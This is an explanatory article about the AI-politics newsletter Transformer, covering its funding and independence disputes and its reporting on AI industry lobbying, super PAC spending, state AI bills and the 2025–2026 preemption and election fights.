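# Transformer newsletter on AI industry lobbying and populist AI politics

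## What Transformer is, who pays for it and what it writes about

Transformer is an online publication about the politics of artificial intelligence (AI). The journalist Shakeel Hashim made it public as a weekly newsletter in 2024 and still edits it. It is published by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI. It shares only its name with the transformer, the neural network design used in most large language models. Much of its work covers who spends money to shape American law, how legislators and voters respond, and how AI safety advocates (people and groups who want rules against catastrophic harm from advanced AI) should deal with the industry and growing public anger at it.

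### From private briefing to newsroom

For about a year before launching Transformer, Hashim sent a private weekly summary of AI news to several hundred people in government, universities and nonprofits. He announced in the launch statement that this briefing would be free to everyone and that he would also publish occasional articles of his own. He had been a journalist at The Economist, run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and advised "many AI safety organisations" on how to present themselves. The Centre is a hub of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of the movement's members rank an AI catastrophe among the gravest dangers.

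In the statement, Hashim called AI "a very big deal", supported regulating it, and wanted closer scrutiny of the powerful people and companies in the field. He wrote that Transformer, like The Economist, would be "unashamedly opinionated". He did not believe in hiding his views in pursuit of "objectivity" (the quotation marks are his), and he trusted readers to make up their own minds. He listed as conflicts his earlier jobs and his post as journalist-in-residence at Tarbell, which got part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that also funds AI safety research and advocacy. He said neither organisation had any control over what he wrote, "but the potential for bias is there". He promised to be accurate and to correct his mistakes.

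The four launch articles fit that outlook. One examined Meta's AI lobbyists, and another covered the departure of safety-minded staff from OpenAI. A third attacked racist and sexist statements by Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group opposed to AI regulation. The fourth, an opinion piece, argued that the quarrel between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about future catastrophe was a convenient distraction for Big Tech.

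In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, an interview by the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025), Hashim said the weekly digest gave most items a single sentence so that busy people could keep up. He used his own reporting for subjects he thought neglected, and for arguments he thought good but had never seen put simply. He mentioned his coverage of the campaign against the California bill SB 1047, including a piece with the journalist Garrison Lovely on what he called "very misleading claims" by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He also thought most reporters wrongly dismissed talk of human-level AI as marketing hype, when the people building it sincerely expected to succeed. At the time, he also worked as grants director at Tarbell, in a programme that funded other journalists' reporting on AI.

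In September 2025 Hashim announced "Transformer 2.0", which turned the newsletter into a newsroom with a managing editor, Jasper Jackson, from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism; a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area, Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience; and an opinion editor, Jamie Condliffe, who had edited DealBook at the New York Times. By April 2026, when it advertised for a head of audience, Transformer had more than 11,000 subscribers and wanted 20,000 by the end of the year. That is a small readership for a news outlet, but Hashim has always aimed at people who make or influence policy, and the advertisement singled out growth in Washington. Transformer's current staff page lists six people, including Veronica Irwin, who covers the capital. It also lists Hashim as a member of the leadership team at Tarbell, which publishes Transformer.

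Transformer's front page in mid-December 2025 gives a fair idea of what it covers. The policy section had two exclusives, on a draft White House order against state AI laws and on the New York governor's plan to rewrite a state bill. The page also had a guide to the groups that protest against AI, an explainer on OpenAI's restructuring and a piece on taxing AI. Some pieces challenged the publication's allies. Ford had written about the drawbacks of AI safety researchers' insularity, and the guest writer Geoff Ralston argued that safety and profit need not conflict. More recent work has turned to AI populism, the politics on left and right that sets ordinary people against AI companies over jobs, power bills, children and concentrated power. In *AI populism's safety problem*, Hashim asks whether populist anger can be useful to people whose main worry is human extinction.

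### The money and the independence question

Transformer takes no advertising or sponsorship. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, its money comes "primarily" from Coefficient Giving, the name that Open Philanthropy adopted in late 2025. The foundation developed to manage the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Transformer gives no percentage, but a public database of AI safety grants, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, records about $26.0 million in gifts to Tarbell as a whole between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of that, or 89 per cent, and the investor Jaan Tallinn gave another 8 per cent. How much of this money goes to Transformer is not public.

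Both of those funders have ties to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When the company announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. Roughly 97 per cent of Tarbell's recorded income comes from Tallinn or from the foundation built on Moskovitz's money. Transformer covers Anthropic constantly, and the company has been friendlier to AI regulation than most of its rivals. These ties prove nothing about any article, but they do mean that safety-minded philanthropy and AI money are less separate than they are usually made out to be.

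Transformer's safeguards are fairly detailed. Funders have no part in choosing or reviewing stories, and Transformer promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter with a serious conflict, such as a spouse at an AI company, may not cover that company directly. Transformer gives anyone it criticises a chance to respond before publication. Contributors also make disclosures. Bye, for example, tells readers of her website in *AI Journalist* that her partner works at Google DeepMind. But the rules have gaps. They exempt friendships from disclosure, which matters because the field is small and the editor used to advise many of its organisations. They also do not mention companies in which a funder holds shares.

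Most of the published criticism concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's fellowship, not Transformer. Tarbell's *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom, with Tarbell paying the fellows. In autumn 2025, a fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC that one of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor. NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a "strict firewall" separated funding from the fellows' work, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". Coefficient Giving denied any involvement in coverage. Tani thought the fellows had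 produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but advised editors to think twice before hosting reporters paid by an outside body with a point of view.

The conservative Washington Examiner published a harsher version. Its *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found safety and regulation among the most frequent subjects. Crosson again answered that fellows and their host newsrooms had complete autonomy. The review is weak evidence of influence, because it didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters over the same months. Several of the topics it counted, such as cheating, bigoted chatbots and the energy use of data centres, are also not closely related to the catastrophes that worry Tarbell's donors. A year later, the newspaper's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*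 (Crozier, 2026) extended the accusation to organisations that warn about AI with backing from Anthropic's allies.

*The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, makes the better objection that funders don't need to interfere with articles because they get their influence by choosing whom to pay. A firewall doesn't address this. Open Philanthropy's description of an early grant gives the objection some support. It gave $575,000 for the Tarbell fellowship under the heading of "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Applied to Transformer, the objection is that a foundation worried about AI pays an editor who was already publicly worried about AI. Even if Hashim wrote every word freely, the foundation would still have paid for more writing that shares its view. The funding matters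 less for articles based on public filings or leaked documents, which readers can check, than for the choice of subjects and for stories that depend on anonymous sources.

Transformer itself came under attack in November 2026. *Jensen Huang should resign* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Nvidia's chief executive, who had admitted to an affair, appeared to have misled investors and staff about his dealings with an executive at a large customer. Huang resigned three days later, and Nvidia's board reappointed him on 23 November. The American site ZeroHedge then brought up the episode in a report on money from Anthropic's investors and AI journalism, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) summarised in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职*. The report mainly targeted a New York Times columnist with a past Tarbell grant, and Crosson's reply dealt only with her. The summary cited no direct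 evidence that investors had interfered with her writing. Hashim's article has no note about funders, and the written rules did not require one, since Nvidia does not fund Transformer. His case against Huang rested on Nvidia's own code of conduct and on reporting by other newspapers, so a reader can judge it without knowing who pays him, though a line about the funders would have been easy to add.

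Such disputes will probably grow along with Tarbell. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that Tarbell had pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on grants to newsrooms and other reporting projects. The first grant was $480,000 for an AI podcast at the American public broadcaster NPR, according to Editor & Publisher's article of the same title.

### The American rules and bills behind the stories

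Money reaches American politics by several routes, and each leaves different records. Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators or officials directly. Federal law doesn't limit how much a company may spend on lobbying, but it requires a quarterly disclosure of the total, the subjects, the lobbyists' names and the chambers or agencies they contacted. The company does not have to state which side it took or how much it spent on each subject, so a company whose filing mentions AI may have spent most of the total lobbying on tax or defence contracts. States run their own disclosure systems.

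A super PAC is a political committee that campaigns in elections. Since two court decisions in 2010, it may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising for or against candidates, as long as it gives them nothing and does not coordinate with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may lobby freely and may also campaign, as long as politics is not its primary purpose. It does not have to name its donors publicly. It can also give to a super PAC, whose report then names the non-profit but not the non-profit's donors.

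Much of this money has gone toward trying to pass or block preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption matters because states wrote the first American laws aimed at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day and the companies that build them. If Congress preempted those laws and put little in their place, companies would face fewer rules. A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, so the draft order that Transformer published in November 2025 would have set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

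Transformer often writes about three state bills. California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 relies mainly on transparency. It requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it gives legal protection to employees who raise safety concerns.

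The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further. It required safety plans and prompt incident reports, and it forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025 Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the entire text with the wording of California's SB 53. Hochul signed the act later that month, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

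## What its reporting found about industry money

### Lobbying filings

*Meet Meta's AI lobbying army*, one of Transformer's launch articles, used the lobbying disclosures Meta filed for the first quarter of 2024. Hashim counted 30 people registered to lobby on AI for the company, half of them employees and half at outside firms. They included a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump and former aides to Chuck Schumer, Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, three senators then working on AI legislation.

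Meta spent $7.64 million on lobbying that quarter. Hashim used the filings and OpenSecrets, a database of political money, to divide it up:

| Where the money went | Amount | Share | How much concerned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firms that listed AI as a subject | $315,000 | 4% | Some or all |
| Meta's in-house lobbying | $6,693,750 | 88% | Unknown |
| Outside firms that listed only other subjects | $631,250 | 8% | None reported |

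Only the $315,000 paid to outside firms is tied to AI, and those firms listed other subjects too. Most of the uncertainty is about the in-house work, because Meta didn't have to report how its own lobbyists divided their time. Assuming the outside firms worked only on AI, Meta spent about $1 million on AI lobbying if its own lobbyists gave it a tenth of their time, and about $3.7 million if they gave it half. The total cannot be more than $7.0 million. Hashim thought a "substantial fraction" of the in-house money "likely" went on AI, which is a sensible guess, though he called his method imperfect.

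This affects the article's comparison of Meta with AI safety advocates. The Center for AI Safety spent $110,000 that quarter and the Center for AI Policy spent $77,501. Both groups focus on AI, while Meta's total covers all its federal lobbying. Using that total, Meta outspent the two groups by about 41 to 1. Counting only the outside firms that listed AI, the ratio is less than 2 to 1. Meta very probably spent far more on AI than the two groups, but the filings don't show how much more. The Center for AI Safety outspent Anthropic, which reported $100,000.

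Hashim's comparison over time is better evidence. By the same count, Meta had no outside lobbyists working on AI a year earlier, and now it had 15. But a firm already working for Meta could have added AI to its list of subjects.

Newer filings show AI developers spending much more. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, almost double its earlier level, and Anthropic almost tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, put their combined second-quarter spending at a record $3.17 million. In the first quarter of 2024, they had spent a combined $440,000. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year before,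 according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in that third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company. That is less than it spent in early 2024, when AI was a much smaller political issue. Lobbying totals are a poor guide to AI lobbying at a company with so many other interests in Washington. They are more useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little except AI, but they don't show what a company asked for. POGO noted that some of these companies favour more oversight.

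### Advertising and state records

Lobbying disclosures don't cover advertising aimed at voters, so Transformer has used Meta's and Google's public libraries of political ads, which give rough figures for each ad's cost and audience. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* examined the American Edge Project, a group with a long record of opposing tech regulation. Between February and June 2024, the group spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads, seen by 6 to 7.5 million people. The ads warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake America. Many asked readers to send their representatives a ready-made letter against "anti-innovation legislation", without naming a bill.

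The library is good evidence of what American Edge told people and roughly what it paid, but not of where the money came from. Tax records and reporting by CNBC show that Meta gave the group $38 million in its 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The group received another $47.5 million in 2021–22 from a source it did not have to name. Transformer therefore showed that Meta had funded American Edge in the past, but "Meta-funded" in the headline could suggest that Meta had paid for these ads, which remains unproven. Meta did not respond. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, defended the campaign as a warning about China and did not address the funding.

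New York's lobbying records reveal more than federal ones because they include details of lobbying contracts. In October 2025, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* used them to examine the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz that opposed the New York bill. The network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. Under one, the firm J Strategies would supply "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook ads. The cost of its ads on X is unknown because X publishes no spending data.

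The contract is unusually direct evidence because it describes a plan to pay for grassroots support. The amount spent on the RAISE Act alone is less certain because some of the money went to fight other New York bills. Transformer also quoted the bill's sponsor, state assembly member Alex Bores, who complained that industry money had "drowned out" the debate, though contracts and ad totals can't show whether he was right.

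### Andreessen Horowitz and the text of SB 1047

*Lies and deception* (2024), Hashim and Lovely's article on California's SB 1047, compared Andreessen Horowitz's public claims with the bill itself and with statements by its author, state senator Scott Wiener. This comparison needed no financial records. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had already defended its claims in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, which the article did not discuss.

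Andreessen Horowitz had claimed that the bill "requires developers to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the hazardous purposes it defined. This was false. The bill at that time required a safety protocol that would "provide reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm", and it specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The firm did not repeat the claim in the letter, where its chief legal officer quoted the same definition and objected that developers had no guidance on what the standard meant, short of certainty. That was a reasonable complaint about drafting, but far milder than the firm's public claim. Legislators later replaced "assurance" with "care", a lower standard.

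The other main claim is harder to judge. Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill's emergency shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, presumably because a developer that publishes a model can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Hashim and Lovely called this false and quoted Wiener, who said the bill had never required developers to keep shutdown powers over "derivative models no longer in their control". In its letter, the firm accepted that the rule covered only derivatives the developer controlled, but argued that it covered the original model whether or not the developer still controlled it. Much depends on whether an unmodified copy of a published model counts as the original or as a derivative, which neither side addressed. Andreessen Horowitz was exaggerating, but its objection had some basis in the bill's wording, and Hashim and Lovely relied too much on the bill's author.

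The article also called Andreessen Horowitz's claims about the bill "outright lies". That charge requires evidence that the firm knew they were false, which comparing them with the bill can't provide. The article's best evidence concerned an older claim, in a 2023 letter to President Biden, that researchers had "resolved" the "black box" problem of how AI models work inside. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted the claim but left it pinned to his Twitter page. The article also reported that Fei-Fei Li had attacked the bill in Fortune without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. It acknowledged that the bill had good-faith critics and named two.

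### Leading the Future and its consultants

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz moved from fighting individual bills to spending on elections. It joined OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale to launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and non-profits that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry and opposes others. Fortune (2025) and Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* put its launch funding at $100 million or more. But Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the network's first filings showed only $50.8 million raised, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

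The network has a main super PAC and two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its 501(c)(4), Build American AI, runs policy ads. Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, a Democratic one, run the network. Their model is Fairshake, the super PAC network through which the cryptocurrency industry spent about $135 million in 2024. Many of Fairshake's ads attacked candidates it considered unfriendly without mentioning crypto. Vlasto is one of Fairshake's spokesmen.

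Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traced many of the network's people to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that Moffatt co-founded. Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, is a former vice president of the firm. Company filings list Jill Barclay, a former managing director of the firm, as the non-profit's legal president. Barclay was previously treasurer of a group that funded attacks on politicians sceptical of crypto. Another Targeted Victory vice president ran Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates on their support for the industry. Build American AI now sends candidates its own questionnaire.

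A follow-up, Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, used tax filings to examine Leamer's other organisation, the Digital First Project. It found that the organisation was a project of American Resolve, a non-profit founded by a Targeted Victory vice president. American Resolve paid Targeted Victory $200,405 of the $266,405 it spent in 2022 and $344,038 of the $399,473 it spent in 2023.

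These records reliably show who held which job and who paid whom, and that some of the same consultants worked for crypto and then for AI, but not that Targeted Victory directs Leading the Future or is paid by it. American Resolve's payments were small and came before Build American AI existed. When Transformer asked Leamer for comment, he accused its funders of an "ideological crusade" against American leadership in AI, but did not provide a list of his own organisations' donors. Transformer printed the accusation and pointed readers to its own list of funders.

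Build American AI later announced that it had 500,000 "grassroots advocates". Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reported that the group said it had found them through online petitions and digital outreach. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads asking people for their contact details, or little more than a dollar per advocate. Some of the ads told viewers that "Congress must act now" and could easily have attracted people who wanted stricter rules. Transformer said it could not tell how many names came from the ads or how committed the people were.

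### OpenAI and Brockman's second donation

Brockman and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. Some OpenAI employees objected, and in May 2026 they pressed the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which described the Brockmans' support as personal. OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations".

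Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* then published text messages that Leamer had sent Transformer on 3 May. Leamer wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When Transformer later asked how the leaders divided the work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that he dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, whose super PAC funded his group. Leading the Future's spokesman denied that OpenAI had ever funded the super PAC or any of its affiliates, and said Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI or been involved with it. She said Lehane had given advice when the super PAC was starting but had no current role.

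The messages are good evidence of what a senior person in the network believed, or at least was willing to tell a reporter, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI paid. Leamer may have used the company's name as shorthand for its president, and Transformer produced no record of a payment. Outsiders can't confirm the denials either, because Build American AI doesn't publish its donors. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the watchdog Campaign Legal Center, lists both OpenAI and Brockman among donors that gave at least $180 million in total to industry-linked political groups. Its summary doesn't give OpenAI's share or identify which groups received it.

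Other claims in the article have weaker evidence. Its claim that Lehane picked Vlasto to help run Leading the Future rests on what people "in AI policy circles" think and on neither organisation having denied it. The article also cites Build American AI's endorsement of an Illinois safety bill, SB 315, shortly after OpenAI endorsed it. That is consistent with OpenAI having influence, but legislators had already passed the bill by then, and the group may just have accepted defeat.

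Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give another $25 million in early 2026, but they never did. Ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which drew on reports in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), written for the news site Semafor, described the dispute from internal Slack messages and credited the staff with making Brockman back down.

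Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in Transformer's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the newsletter's reporting had "reportedly" helped fuel the employees' anger. That may be true, but the dates suggest the article with Leamer's messages played only a modest role. The donation was already overdue by April, employees confronted Lehane in May, and the article appeared only after OpenAI's statement in June. Lovely is also not an entirely independent witness to Transformer's influence, having written the SB 1047 article with Hashim.

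### Undisclosed donors on the safety side

Transformer has also investigated groups whose aims are close to its own. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety rules and funds three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. When Anthropic gave it $20 million in early 2026, most news outlets, including Transformer, assumed that the money would help to elect candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected this, reporting that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger" without that money.

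The restriction raised the question of who was paying for the group's election work. Public First Action had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded that all of it must have come from other donors than Anthropic. The group would not name those donors. The article called the group a "dark money" vehicle and noted the irony that it campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent. The arithmetic is correct, although Anthropic's gift could still have helped indirectly by covering the group's educational work and freeing other donors' money for elections.

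Transformer contrasted this with Leading the Future, which names all the donors to its super PAC. The comparison makes the industry side look slightly more transparent than it is. Build American AI had about $50 million in the bank by August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Filings showed that Leading the Future had given it only $500,000 by the end of 2025, and Build American AI does not have to name its other donors. However, it spends its money on policy campaigns, while Public First Action was passing anonymous money to super PACs that support and oppose candidates.

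The most damaging of these articles, *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*, revealed that Public First Action had given the Latino Victory Fund $2 million to support Manny Rutinel in a Colorado primary for the House of Representatives. The fund spent $1 million on ads for Rutinel and $1 million on ads against his opponent. Its online ads appeared to focus on immigration, drug prices and voting rights, not AI. The arrangement was legal, and Public First Action confirmed the payment. But the fund did not have to report it until weeks after the vote, and Transformer published the story the day after Rutinel won.

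Public First Action says it has raised $80 million. Anthropic gave $20 million and had added nothing by the end of June, a source told Axios for *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If both figures are right, about $60 million came from others. The non-profit's other donors are anonymous, so readers cannot check whether they include any of Transformer's funders. Some supporters give openly to the super PACs. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of them.

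Transformer does investigate its own side, and these stories embarrassed a group that many of its readers probably support. But it criticizes that side more gently. It said the safety PACs "should be more transparent", while it accused the industry of "dirty politics" and "outright lies".

Readers can follow some of the money with Transformer's *AI Policy FEC Tracker*, which collects new Federal Election Commission filings every six hours. It covers spending for and against candidates, transfers between committees and donations by employees of AI companies. Transformer chooses which committees to include and identifies employees by the employer they name on the form. The tracker can't show who donated to a 501(c)(4), and money that passes through a committee with no known link to AI, as in Colorado, is easy to miss until a reporter finds it.

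## What votes and elections showed about industry power and public anger

Votes give some idea of what the industry got for the spending disclosed in filings. Transformer made several claims about who was winning, and events between July 2025 and November 2026 tested them.

### The moratorium vote

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. They attached this moratorium to a budget bill because such bills need only 50 Senate votes instead of the usual 60. Everything in a budget bill has to concern federal money, so in June the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described unusually wide opposition that included Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right, Elizabeth Warren on the left, and 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans.

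The outcome depended largely on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had criticised the moratorium. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she and Senator Ted Cruz, a leading supporter of the moratorium, agreed on 29 June to cut it to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of creators' likenesses. Blackburn reportedly also hoped Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

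That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the exemptions might not do what Blackburn wanted. Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly started calling Blackburn's office, and Davis said he had urged Trump not to endorse the provision. Late on Monday Blackburn dropped the compromise and signed on to an amendment removing the moratorium. Cruz saw that he had lost and backed the amendment too, and the Senate passed it 99–1.

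Hashim had tweeted that Monday that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". He admitted his mistake in the next newsletter but called the result a victory for anti-tech groups more than for AI safety. As evidence, he pointed out that Blackburn had accepted the deal when she thought it exempted child safety and creators, even though it had no exemption for state laws on catastrophic risk. She backed out only when she learned that it might not exempt child safety and creators after all. Hashim bet that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would have passed.

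This is a reasonable reading of Blackburn, although Bannon and Davis were pressing her while the analysis was circulating, so the timing can't separate their influence from that of the analysis. The reading is harder to extend to the rest of the Senate. The 99–1 count is weak evidence of how many senators opposed the moratorium, because its own champion had given up by then. Congress never voted on a narrower version, so nobody can settle Hashim's bet. He also gave LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation much of the credit for changing Blackburn's mind, so safety groups played a large part, even if their work was effective because other people were worried about children.

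### The defence bill and the executive order

Preemption returned in November 2025, and Transformer's *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round* describes one week of the push. On Monday the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the idea on Tuesday, reportedly hours after meeting Nathan Leamer of Build American AI. On Wednesday Transformer published the leaked draft of an executive order against state AI laws, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, immediately used it to threaten Congress. By Thursday House Republican leaders were reportedly asking the White House to hold the order back while they negotiated.

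Hashim had thought the preemption effort was unlikely to succeed, and Scalise conceded defeat in early December. In Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, Hashim credited the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, Trump supporters, AI safety advocates and the left. He wrote that preempting state laws "without a meaningful federal substitute is dead in the water", and that the industry would have to start the next round from a weaker position.

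The second defeat is weaker evidence of public anger than the first. This time preemption needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block it alone. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee also opposed putting it in his bill.

Trump signed the order on 11 December. According to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*, the final order kept the leaked draft's task force to sue states and its threat to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It no longer criticised California's SB 53 by name, and it promised that the administration's proposal for a federal law would leave state child-safety protections alone. Blackburn had wanted the same exemption in June, which fits Hashim's view that child safety had political protection that catastrophic risk lacked.

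Hashim called the order "legally messy" and expected Democratic states to ignore it. He also wrote that the AI industry didn't want it, but later reporting weakens that claim. Two months later, Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* cited a Bloomberg report, based on one source close to the White House, that Andreessen Horowitz had "helped guide the administration on what to put in" the order. Some companies may have disliked the order while one of the industry's most active investors helped shape it.

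### What happened to the RAISE Act

The industry did better in New York. Governor Hochul's proposed rewrite of the RAISE Act removed important restrictions on potentially harmful models and the bill's higher penalties. The version she signed was also far weaker than the original bill. Veronica Irwin wrote in Transformer that the changes came "apparently at the behest of" the investors behind Leading the Future, but she cited no document or named witness.

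Bores, the bill's sponsor, preferred to stress that a governor had signed an AI safety law just after Trump threatened to punish states for passing them. The signing was a defeat for anyone who wanted no state law at all. But companies that had lost two public fights in Congress got much of what they wanted through the governor's private negotiations with legislators, so their record in Congress understates their power.

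### Fairshake and the trouble with win rates

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Transformer wrote that Fairshake, the crypto network the group was modeled on, had "shown that such spending gets results". Hashim's reasons were that Fairshake had won almost all of its races in 2024 and had probably scared other politicians into going easy on crypto.

The first reason is weak, because a super PAC can get a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Transformer came to accept this in March 2026, after Leading the Future won its first three primaries, having spent at least $500,000 on each. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the wins all but guaranteed three friendly lawmakers, but one of the three, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, lost in November. Irwin pointed out in Transformer that the other two, Chris Gober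 and Jessica Steinmann in Texas, had Trump's endorsement and took more than half the vote, so neither primary was close. Public First's three Texas candidates all went to run-offs, and Valerie Foushee narrowly won in North Carolina after the network spent $1.62 million to help her. Irwin concluded that Public First was spending where it might change the result.

Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent for 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 contested ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

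The most telling case is Ohio, where Fairshake claimed credit when the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning, more than it had ever spent on one race, and he won. The ads may still have reduced his vote. But Fairshake's claim to have beaten him in 2024, a bad year for Democrats, looks doubtful now that he has won in a good year for the party despite record spending against him.

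Hashim's second reason, fear, may matter more, but it is harder to test because election results don't show when legislators quietly drop a bill for fear of a super PAC.

### The Bores race

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. In February Irwin predicted that if Bores lost, other Democrats would become more fearful of AI regulation, and that if he won, they might have "found their blueprint". Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the June primary, after Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him.

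Spending does not easily explain the result, because more of it supported Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million. Leading the Future also attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, so a voter could turn against him without having any view on AI. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation.

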